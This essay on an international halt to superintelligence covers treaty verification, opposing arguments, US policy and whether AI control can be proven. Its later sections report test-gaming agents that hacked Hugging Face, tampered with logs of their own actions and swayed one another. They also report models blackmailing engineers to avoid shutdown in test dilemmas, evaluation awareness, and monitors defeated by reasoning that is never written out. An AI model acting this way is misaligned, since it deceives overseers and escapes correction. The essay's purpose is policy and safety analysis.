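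Nobody yet knows how to check reliably what an existing model is being used for. This matters if the model can do AI research, because its owner could make progress without a prohibited training run. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not capable enough for this to be a large problem. That judgement is out of date, since by May 2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's new code. Scher and colleagues had warned that once AI could automate much of its own development, a treaty would have to control how people ran models as well as how they trained them. Their draft treaty would now need controls on running models, and checking how models are used is the part of verification that most needs research.

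Inspections need no new technology. Under the draft, a country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, and officials could search vehicles leaving the site before then. But the Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues took as their model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. Adopting that rule would remove each country's veto even while the treaty's Council had only two members, because both would have to vote to stop an inspection.

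Without that change, the two would depend on spies and whistleblowers to catch each other. The draft would cancel confidentiality agreements that prevent people from reporting violations, and would offer informants and their families asylum. Governments could pass such laws now. Anyone working on a large project might talk, but the US military kept the purpose of the Manhattan Project secret while employing about 130,000 people. Hausenloy and colleagues cite this to argue that MAGIC could keep its secrets. It also suggests that a government could hide a large AI project from the public, though perhaps not from a rival, since Soviet spies learned about the atomic bomb.

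### How far the nuclear parallel goes

Scher and colleagues find a precedent for almost every article of the treaty, mostly in nuclear arms control. They caution that these precedents show only that governments can agree to such measures, not that the measures would work for AI.

A large data centre is about as easy to detect as a missile silo, but the activity inside it is harder to detect than most nuclear work. Enriching uranium leaves particles that inspectors can collect on a cloth, and a nuclear test shakes the ground. A training run leaves no such trace, and somebody can copy the finished model onto a few drives. The 1963 test ban left out underground explosions because countries could not reliably detect them. An AI treaty could likewise begin by covering only the largest data centres, although a superintelligence might not require one if algorithms keep improving.

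Dual use is a bigger difficulty, because the same AI chips can serve customers and train a forbidden model. Uranium is easier to monitor. Most power stations use uranium enriched to about 5%, while weapons usually need around 90%, so inspectors can measure how close a country is to a bomb. Giving up larger warheads also cost the superpowers little money, whereas a halt would sacrifice medical and economic gains. Finke notes that this makes an AI treaty resemble environmental agreements as well as arms control. The Montreal Protocol succeeded partly because industry had substitutes for the chemicals it banned. Aguirre would say that Tool AI is the substitute here, but it would have to be good enough that governments did not want the banned systems.

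The small number of actors is the most encouraging part of the comparison with nuclear arms control, at least for now. Only a handful of companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, can build frontier models, and they depend on a few chipmakers. Washington and Moscow negotiated their main missile treaties bilaterally, yet the first START treaty still took nine years of intermittent talks. AI would advance too quickly for talks that long, and more countries will be able to build dangerous systems as hardware and algorithms improve.

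A halt on superintelligence would also have to succeed more completely than nuclear control has. The world has so far survived the spread of nuclear weapons, but if MIRI is right, it would not survive a single failure to stop superintelligence. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members and probably kept many countries from building nuclear weapons, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and acquired them. North Korea left the treaty and first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

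### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

AI companies took their warnings to the UN Security Council on September 23, 2026, at a meeting on AI that France convened. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reported warnings that AI systems could soon improve themselves and escape human control. Amodei told the Council that badly managed AI could threaten "humanity as a whole," according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He asked countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing and for loss of control. Altman warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI." Both wanted international safeguards and opposed one company or country holding all the power.

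Their requests stopped well short of a halt but could lead towards one. Scher and colleagues describe a path to their agreement in which the United States and China would first share information and research ways to verify compliance, then warn each other before large training runs, and finally negotiate limits. Amodei's common tests and verification work would fit the first step.

Britain and France supported regulation. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the companies were right that preventing disaster "cannot be left to them." He promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to seek a single set of global safety standards. His French counterpart, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared AI to the atom, which countries had to regulate to get its benefits and avoid the worst. Neither called for a ban, and the British government had already rejected one at home.

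The United States refused. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create new global governance. The day before, President Trump had rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The United States can veto Security Council resolutions, so the Council cannot impose a halt against its wishes.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, criticised countries that form technological cliques and urged governments to promote open-source models instead. Promoting them would be difficult to combine with MIRI's draft, because nobody can recall a powerful model once a developer publishes it. The draft could then only limit how much further people trained it.

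Responding for the Future of Life Institute the next day, Aguirre called the week's appeals "inspiring" but wanted every country to adopt licensing and his other demands immediately. None of these measures requires a treaty. A large market that shut out unsafe companies could pressure developers abroad, as the European Union often does with its product rules, but it would have much less influence over a company or army that built a superintelligence for its own use.

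## The case against a halt

President Trump opposes a halt partly because he does not believe in the danger. In September 2026 he said he would not allow a slowdown and called fears of a superintelligence that threatens human existence a hoax, as CBS News reported in *Trump vows to form "AI Force"*. Other opponents take the danger seriously but think a halt would do more harm than good, and their reasons vary. Someone worried about delayed cures may not object to a powerful AI regulator, while a civil libertarian may fear the regulator more than the delay.

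### What delay would cost

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to make extinction from AI a serious academic subject, but in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) he argues for building superintelligence fairly soon. Some supporters of a halt compare this to Russian roulette, while he compares it to risky heart surgery for a patient who will soon die without the operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that did what people wanted could cure all diseases and reverse ageing.

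His simplest model compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Without it, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. If it kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that it kills everyone immediately. Building it raises life expectancy if:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence raised the average from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be about 33%.

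In a second model, Bostrom lets developers wait while safety research reduces the risk. They should usually launch at once if the risk starts low, but if it starts higher, the best delay is typically a few years, and under ten. Waiting makes less sense if safety research is very fast, because it soon finishes, or very slow, because it achieves little. Under many of his assumptions, developers should move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. But he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

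The 97% figure is a poor guide to policy. A gamble can raise average life expectancy and still kill nearly everyone who takes it. Most people would refuse a gamble that was 97% likely to kill their children. The model also leaves out future generations. Bostrom acknowledges in his online introduction to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a full answer would have to consider other factors. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* found that risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people should accept larger risks.

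In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. At 58, he is old enough to gain a lot from earlier cures, but he fears that AI will kill him before he is 65.

A rough calculation, meant only as an illustration, shows how much depends on the length of the delay and the chance of disaster. At 170,000 a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.75% of a world population of 8.3 billion. Suppose superintelligence would prevent a share *s* of those deaths, and a disaster would kill everyone. If a delay of *T* years lowers the chance of disaster from *p* to *q*, it saves lives overall when:

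*p* − *q* > 0.0075 × *s* × *T*

The table gives the longest delay that would be worthwhile if the delay halved the risk.

| Chance of disaster without a delay | If superintelligence would prevent every death | If it would prevent a quarter of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 months | 2 years 8 months |
| 5% | 3 years 4 months | 13 years |
| 20% | 13 years | 53 years |

By this measure, the extra year or two that Amodei wants would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by more than 1.5 percentage points. A permanent ban is much harder to justify, because its harm keeps growing after safety research has stopped making progress. Waiting would look better if the calculation included future generations, and worse if it included benefits of AI other than survival.

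The economic cost of a short halt is uncertain. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, calls AI a major driver of recent US growth. The economist Jason Furman estimated in November 2026 that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the stock market boom. He called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large." A halt would put some of that investment at risk, since much of it is a bet on future models. People who expect AGI to do most human work would estimate a far higher cost, but their estimate would include growth that has not happened yet.

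### Could Tool AI deliver the benefits?

Supporters of a halt reply that people can have most of the benefits without AGI. In Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*, Aguirre writes that Tool AI can yield "(almost) everything humanity wants." He argues that AI companies should give biologists better tools instead of replacing them. He admits that curing all diseases would then take longer, and calls this "a real cost." But he says that if AGI does offer something more, people can build it once it is safe, and almost everyone will still benefit. Bostrom's figures are a good reason to doubt that last claim, because about 620 million people would die during a ten-year wait if death rates stayed the same.

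AlphaFold is the best evidence for Aguirre's view. Google DeepMind has used it to predict the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 structures that scientists had worked out in laboratories over several decades. Narrow systems can do extremely well when they have that many correct answers to learn from, but nobody has a similar collection of successful treatments for Alzheimer's disease.

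In mathematics, general models made the bigger advances in 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 analysis on LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. The same month, Radar Digital reported that Google DeepMind had proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory. The company used a team of agents running an internal version of Gemini 4, its general-purpose model, with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

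The claim that narrow systems would deliver most of the benefits looks wrong for mathematics. Aguirre writes that nobody needs an AI nuclear physicist, because the world already has human ones. But the world also had human mathematicians, and they had failed for decades to solve some of these problems.

But his definition of Tool AI is broader than that claim. It includes general systems that only answer questions, and systems with several parts that people can monitor and understand. A mathematician directing a few agents might fit this definition, but a large team of agents that chose its own problems and worked for weeks would be much closer to what he wants to forbid.

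Success in mathematics is also weak evidence of how quickly AGI would cure diseases. A computer can check a proof in hours or days, so mathematicians can use a result without trusting the AI that produced it. Researchers have to give a drug to patients and wait to find out whether it works. A general model might suggest better drugs, but it could not remove that wait.

The benefits lost to a halt also depend on when it begins. If governments had frozen AI at GPT-4's level in 2023 and kept it there, they would have prevented most of these results. MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep using existing models, so a halt now would sacrifice only what later models could add. The Sanders-Casar Act could sacrifice more, because its list of forbidden traits may cover models already in use.

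### Are the dangers too speculative?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread through society over decades. They consider catastrophe from misaligned AI the most speculative risk they discuss. They would make society more resilient, for example by improving software security, rather than restrict who can build powerful AI. In their view, nobody knows *p* in the calculation above well enough to justify a halt.

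Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present dangers. She pointed out that military AI systems "are already used to kill people." A ban on superintelligence would not take those systems out of service. The ABC News report also lists mass surveillance and the environmental effects of data centres as neglected problems.

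David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's science and technology council, makes a cruder version of the argument, blaming calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex." AI companies do have something to gain from sounding worried. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and their warnings helped present them as careful leaders of a powerful industry. But those warnings could still be right, and Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, had no such obvious interest when he resigned that month and called for a pause.

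The hacking incidents of 2026 weaken the claim that loss of control is purely speculative. They did harm in the present, so Shoker's complaint is a reason to take them more seriously. Nobody can estimate the probability of human extinction from a few incidents, but the incidents alone are enough to justify requiring better containment or independent testing. A government would need much more evidence to justify stopping development for decades.

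### Do strict rules protect the largest companies?

In November 2025, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused people who warn about AI of seeking regulatory capture. He said they wanted open models to be "regulated out of existence." Compliance burdens small firms most because much of its cost is fixed.

A rule that requires developers to be able to monitor, correct and shut down their models would also in effect ban publishing the weights of any model it covers, because developers lose those abilities once the weights are public.

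Washington's testing arrangements give some support to the worry about capture by large companies. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies in August. The meeting produced a voluntary framework for frontier models, which the government kept private, and smaller labs were unhappy. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Small developers will struggle to prepare for rules they cannot read. But this happened under a voluntary system, so rejecting strict laws would not by itself prevent capture.

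A halt would probably hurt the largest companies most, because they train the frontier models. Licensing is easier for established companies to survive than for newcomers, so the capture argument is stronger against licensing than against a halt.

Aguirre, who would restrict what developers can publish, accepts that safety conflicts with spreading power widely. But he doubts that open models would do much to spread power, since Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate operating systems despite open alternatives. That comparison is weak, because most web servers run on Linux, an open system that Google also used to build Android.

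Aguirre would rather spread power through publicly owned or nonprofit AI, and through AI assistants with a legal duty to serve their users. More people might benefit from AI under these arrangements, but a small company or a university could not modify a frontier model for its own use.

### What a government could do with the power

Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, objected to the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence partly because of who might end up building superintelligence. He argued that scientists could not agree it was safe unless somebody experimented with it, and that under a prohibition a body run by governments, which already control armies and police, would probably do this. A ban meant to protect the public could therefore give governments a monopoly on the most powerful technology ever made. The proposed multinational institution MAGIC would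 have this problem.

A regulator could abuse its power long before anyone built a superintelligence. An agency that can refuse to license a dangerous model could also refuse to license one that produced criticism of the president. Governments already care about what models output. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists a July 2025 order that stops federal agencies from using models with "ideological biases or social agendas." The order covers only models the government uses, but officials with a licensing power could try to apply the same test to all models.

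Recent changes at CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, make this worry more concrete. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally, although the centre is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) said the centre also had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. If Congress created a licensing system soon, it would probably rely on the centre's staff.

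Aguirre replies that AGI would concentrate power whether or not governments regulated it. Rulers and companies now depend on large numbers of people, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. An organisation that controlled AGI could replace those people. The power to refuse a licence is limited by comparison, and Congress could limit it further by requiring public reasons and quick appeals. Those protections would be weaker for the chip registers, inspections and research restrictions that a worldwide halt would need, since officials would want to keep much of that work secret.

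### What the Trump administration does instead

The Trump administration promotes rapid AI development and relies mostly on voluntary cooperation from companies. In January 2025, Trump signed an order reversing Biden's AI policies. That July, he issued the AI Action Plan, which recommends nearly a hundred federal actions to speed up innovation, build infrastructure and strengthen American influence abroad. *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* says the country is in a race for "global dominance in artificial intelligence."

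In November 2025, the president launched the Genesis Mission to use AI for scientific discovery (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission*, 2025). It resembles the national programme of scientific research with AI that Aguirre had proposed, though he would combine his with a ban on AGI.

#### Testing by agreement

The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), dated June 2, 2026, sets out the main testing arrangements. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models," using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. In an earlier draft, the period was 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier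 version of AI executive order* (2026).

The order has two large gaps as a defence against uncontrollable AI. A developer can refuse to take part, and the tests for designating a model cover only cyber ability, so a model that was good at deceiving its operators but mediocre at hacking could fall outside the framework.

The order also states that its testing section does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's newest models, so the administration rejected a licensing system but kept another way to block a model.

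On September 29, leading companies also signed a public agreement with the administration, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as their preferred term for AI, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. Officials now use that term for both ordinary AI and the systems that Sanders and Casar want to ban. Vice President JD Vance praised working with companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.

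On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) says the force would have to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions," so the administration's policy may be less settled than Trump's speeches suggest.

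The task force's chairs and company leaders agreed on December 3 to set deadlines for four goals of the accord. They gave companies until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The accord is still not binding, so a company that missed the deadline would face embarrassment and perhaps White House pressure, but no penalty under the accord.

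#### The fight over state laws

The administration has been less willing to let states decide for themselves. On December 11, 2025, Trump ordered the attorney general to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut off some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard," and that in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override conflicting state AI laws such as Colorado's.

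None of these steps is a statute. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that neither a president nor the commission can override state laws. States seem to agree. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that many kept regulating AI after the December order. Still, the threat of a lawsuit may have some effect. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department. The state had already amended the law once, though, so the lawsuits may not have been the main reason.

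Congress could settle how far states may regulate AI developers. Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19, one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed making the federal rules a minimum instead. California or New York could then keep stricter requirements, but someone would have to decide which state laws were stricter. The new Democratic House will take up that question in January 2027.

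## Can developers show that an advanced AI is controllable?

A law that demands evidence of control amounts to a permanent ban if developers can never produce that evidence. Whether they can depends largely on what the law accepts. A regulator could ask for test results, for a safety case that puts a limit on the risk, or for the formal proof that the Future of Life Institute would require for AGI. The differences are easiest to see in a much simpler machine, such as an electric water heater that must never heat its water above 80°C.

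### Test results

An engineer could run the heater for a month and record the temperature. If the water reached 85°C, the heater would have failed. If it didn't, the engineer would know how the heater behaves in similar conditions, but not what happens when a part wears out.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) think AI developers are in much the same position. They grant that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without help, it probably fails less than once in a million miles. That inference is generous, because a car that failed once per million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of covering the distance without a failure. The estimate also goes out of date if other drivers start to behave more aggressively around driverless cars.

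With AI, people look for the cases that testers missed. OpenAI examined ChatGPT for months before releasing it, and users found ways round its safety measures within a day. A model can also make a test unreliable. According to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about research at Google DeepMind, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got an apparently perfect score of 0% on Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour, but it had recognised that it was being tested.

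Tests can therefore establish that a system is not under control, but a clean result means much less.

### A safety case with a bounded risk

Now suppose the engineer fits a separate cut-out that switches the heater off if the thermostat sticks. The thermostat sticks about once in 100 years, and the cut-out fails one time in 1,000. If the two faults are independent, the water overheats about once in 100,000 years. But if limescale can jam both parts at once, the water could overheat closer to once in 100 years.

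A safety case for an AI can combine safeguards in the same way. If two monitors each miss 1% of a model's dangerous actions and their mistakes are independent, together they miss one in 10,000. But if both work by reading the model's written reasoning, a model that reasons without writing can get past both, and the second monitor adds almost no protection.

This problem is getting worse. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI likewise found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is working on monitors that inspect a model's internal activity, which would add a second kind of safeguard to a safety case.

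A good safety case gives the regulator a number to compare with a legal limit and a list of assumptions that critics can challenge. But it can't cover a type of failure that nobody has thought of. Bridge builders once had the same problem. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and a deeper theory of civil engineering later cut failures to under 0.4% a decade. Nobody has a comparable theory of neural networks, so any estimate of an AGI's risk of escaping control would be mostly guesswork today. A developer might be able to defend an estimate for a weaker system with few powers.

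### Formal proof

The proposal in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* has three parts, and the heater can have all of them:

- A world model describes how the surroundings behave. Here, the water warms by at most 2°C a minute with the element on and doesn't warm with it off, and the thermometer is never wrong by more than 1°C.
- A specification states what must always be true. Here, the water never exceeds 80°C.
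- A verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification, as long as the world model is right.

Suppose the controller turns the element on for the next minute only if the thermometer reads 75°C or less. Let *T* be the true temperature at the start of a minute, and assume it is no higher than 80°C. There are two cases:

Reading above 75°C: the element stays off, so the next temperature is at most *T* ≤ 80°C.

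Reading of 75°C or less: *T* ≤ 76°C, so the next temperature is at most 76 + 2 = 78°C.

In both cases the water is still at or below 80°C a minute later. The same argument applies to every later minute, so a tank that starts cold never overheats.

The proof covers every possible sequence of readings. But if the thermometer sticks at 60°C, the heater can boil the water even though the proof is valid, because the world model was wrong. The specification is also incomplete, since a heater that never switches on would satisfy it. *Legionella* bacteria breed in lukewarm water, and someone has to know that before they can add a minimum temperature.

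Dalrymple and colleagues accept weaker guarantees, such as a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm, where a complete proof isn't feasible. They want the world model to include every future effect that matters for safety and to overestimate the danger where it is uncertain. Such a model can be written in a few lines for a heater, but for an AGI it would have to include the people the AGI talks to.

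#### The case for demanding it

Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably safe systems* starts from a hostile AI that is smarter than its testers. Such an AI could fake other evidence of its safety, but not a valid proof. A program of only 300 lines can check any proof in one widely used formal system.

Tegmark and Omohundro add an argument from Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every model of a theory has a proof. Computers have a finite number of states, so if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a capable enemy may find it. The logic is sound for an idealised computer, but a proof might exist and be far too long for anyone to find. The argument also doesn't cover the engineers and power supplies around the machine.

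Tegmark and Omohundro's method has four steps: discover the algorithm, write the specification, write code to meet it, and prove that the code does. In 2023 they thought the last two steps were the hard ones. Engineers had proved a small operating-system core called seL4 correct, but only with enormous effort. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to make such work routine.

They were largely right about the proofs. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of AI agents working under one researcher wrote it in 11 days. A regulator who demands a long formal proof is no longer demanding decades of work from a team of specialists.

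Nobody has yet written the specification for a controllable AGI as a theorem, so the agents have nothing to prove. By contrast, mathematicians had agreed for centuries on the statement of Fermat's theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had also published a human proof in 1995. Tegmark and Omohundro would have humans write the specification for AGI, with AI helping to spot omissions.

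#### Why "never resists being turned off" is hard to specify

An off-switch for the heater needs one more line in the specification: whenever someone presses the switch, the element is off within a second. The Future of Life Institute wants a proof that an AGI "will never resist being turned off." A rule that the AI stops within a second of an operator pressing the switch would not be enough, because the AI could satisfy it by preventing anyone from pressing the switch.

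So the specification must also forbid the AI from deceiving the operator or hiding its mistakes. But it can't forbid every argument against a shutdown, because an AI managing hospital ventilators should warn an operator who is about to turn it off. To distinguish a fair warning from manipulation, the specification would need something like a formal account of what the operator would have decided with full and honest information, and no such account exists.

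The meaning of "off" is also unclear. An agent may have started a program on another computer or handed part of its task to other agents. If these keep running after the original agent stops, the developer has to decide whether the system counts as off. An AI that makes backups for a good reason might break the rule without trying to avoid shutdown.

The heater's controller has one rule, and anyone can see which line operates the element. A large neural network has billions of numbers instead, and none of them is a rule for shutdown. Tegmark and Omohundro propose replacing such networks with ordinary programs that contain what the networks have learned. One way to write these programs would be to use interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, to turn the network into code.

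Progress on that route has been disappointing. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering, and Lindsey describes a similar shift at Anthropic over the following year. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still hope to read a network the way people read a program, but they studied a model with a single layer, while GPT-3 had 96 layers in 2020. AI might speed up this research, as it did with proofs, but Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an AI may need to reach the level of AGI before it can explain its own knowledge as code, which some researchers think would be too late.

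A developer could prove a more modest claim about hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro also propose secure hardware that blocks forbidden actions whatever the AI tries to do, such as a DNA synthesiser that won't run without a proof of safety. Engineers could similarly verify a circuit that cuts power to a data centre. This would be useful because it works without anyone understanding the neural network, but it would not help if the AI had already copied itself elsewhere or if the operators didn't know they had a reason to cut the power.

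For now, a law that required formal proof of full controllability would ban any AGI that runs on a neural network, and faster theorem-proving alone will not change that.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's operators didn't know they had a reason to intervene when agents in one of the company's internal security tests broke into Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI found out about a week later. By then, Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion.

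The direct losses were modest. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents obtained limited private data and some credentials, and copied some private test material to a public page. OpenAI's own customers lost no data. The company also delayed its research and put its largest planned training run on hold.

OpenAI invited outsiders to study what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at its offices for a total of six days on behalf of the evaluator METR, and looked mainly at one week of activity. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

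The reviewers concluded that the agents could produce answers to their test within hours of first communicating, whereas early accounts said that they were looking for answers. The agents put most of their effort into getting the automated scorer to accept those answers as legitimately obtained, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They also tampered with records of their own actions. OpenAI adds that the agents had misunderstood the scorer, so the attack did not improve their results.

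The agents influenced one another, which makes a safety case harder to write. OpenAI had given them separate tasks and meant them to work alone. Some refused to join in, and a few argued against particular tactics, but others dropped their objections after a message from another agent. A developer who had measured how often a single agent misbehaves, and assumed that each would decide independently, would have badly underestimated the risk.

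OpenAI also found reasons for optimism. It had run the test without many of the safeguards it uses for customers, and in later measurements those safeguards reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by more than a factor of 100. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI had improved its monitors with hindsight, so the estimate is a poor guide to how they would handle a new kind of failure.

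The incident changed the politics because loss of control was no longer hypothetical. In a September 2026 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin puts the attack first among the causes of that month's shift in opinion. He also credits an Anthropic report on people seeking help with biological weapons, and the public's growing experience of AI's capabilities. OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot." Within weeks, both supporters of a ban and company heads who wanted only to slow down were citing it.

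### How far alignment training carries over

Safeguards restrain a model that would otherwise misbehave. Alignment training is meant to produce a model that needs little restraint, but developers can train it on only a small share of the situations it will encounter. Lindsey writes that such training "often generalizes poorly," and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

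Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found some training that carries over better. The tests were fictional dilemmas in which a model could, for instance, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in very similar dilemmas reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%.

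Kutasov and colleagues then trained Claude on quite different conversations, in which a *user* faced the dilemma and Claude gave advice. This worked as well as the larger set with about a twenty-eighth of the text. It also did better on a broader audit of the model's behaviour, whereas training on test-like cases had not reduced misalignment on the separate audits. They warn that training on the test can make evaluators' work harder, because it removes the visible symptom but leaves most of the problem. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but it still misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

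Another of their methods was to train a model on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about AIs behaving admirably. In one experiment, this cut blackmail from 65% of cases to 19%, a big improvement, though it did not eliminate the behavior. The benefits of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Related work suggests why good examples are not enough. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave both the same alignment training. The models could still end up with different values. An inspector who checked only the later training examples would have seen no difference between the models.

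AI may be able to do much of the work of fixing alignment failures. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, used Claude-based agents to reduce ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The agents' best fixes also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each. Chen and colleagues chose these failures because they already had public benchmarks, but there is no trusted benchmark for control over an AGI.

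So Lindsey and Kutasov can both be right. Developers have found methods that reduce bad behaviour in situations well outside the training examples, but they can't yet predict how far a method will generalize, which a safety case would require. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that most current language models were "pretty well aligned," but he was still very worried about future ones. By September 2026, according to Martin, Hubinger had echoed a former colleague's warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

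### Is control impossible, or just difficult?

Aguirre argues in *Control Inversion* that no amount of such work will be enough for superintelligence. He says that meaningful control requires people to be able to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. During the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could still shut its agents down, but it didn't understand what they were doing and its limits on them had failed.

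Aguirre gives three reasons why people could not keep these abilities. First, control is a contest, and people would lose it to an opponent that is faster and better at strategy. Second, even a perfectly aligned superintelligence would think too fast and too deeply for people to supervise. If it worked 50 times as fast as its supervisor, it would do ten weeks' work in an eight-hour day, and the supervisor could only approve summaries. Third, competition pushes companies to hand more decisions to AI and to skimp on safeguards. In a passage quoted by the newsletter Import AI, he calls the race to build such systems "ultimately self-defeating" because the winner would lose power to the machine.

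The argument about speed is the best of the three because it doesn't depend on the AI being hostile. But people already control machines that act much faster than they do. A car's brake computer reacts long before the driver could, and the driver is in control because engineers fixed in advance what the computer may do. This kind of control would work for a superintelligence only if somebody could write down its limits, which is the specification problem again. The argument about competition concerns incentives, which laws can change.

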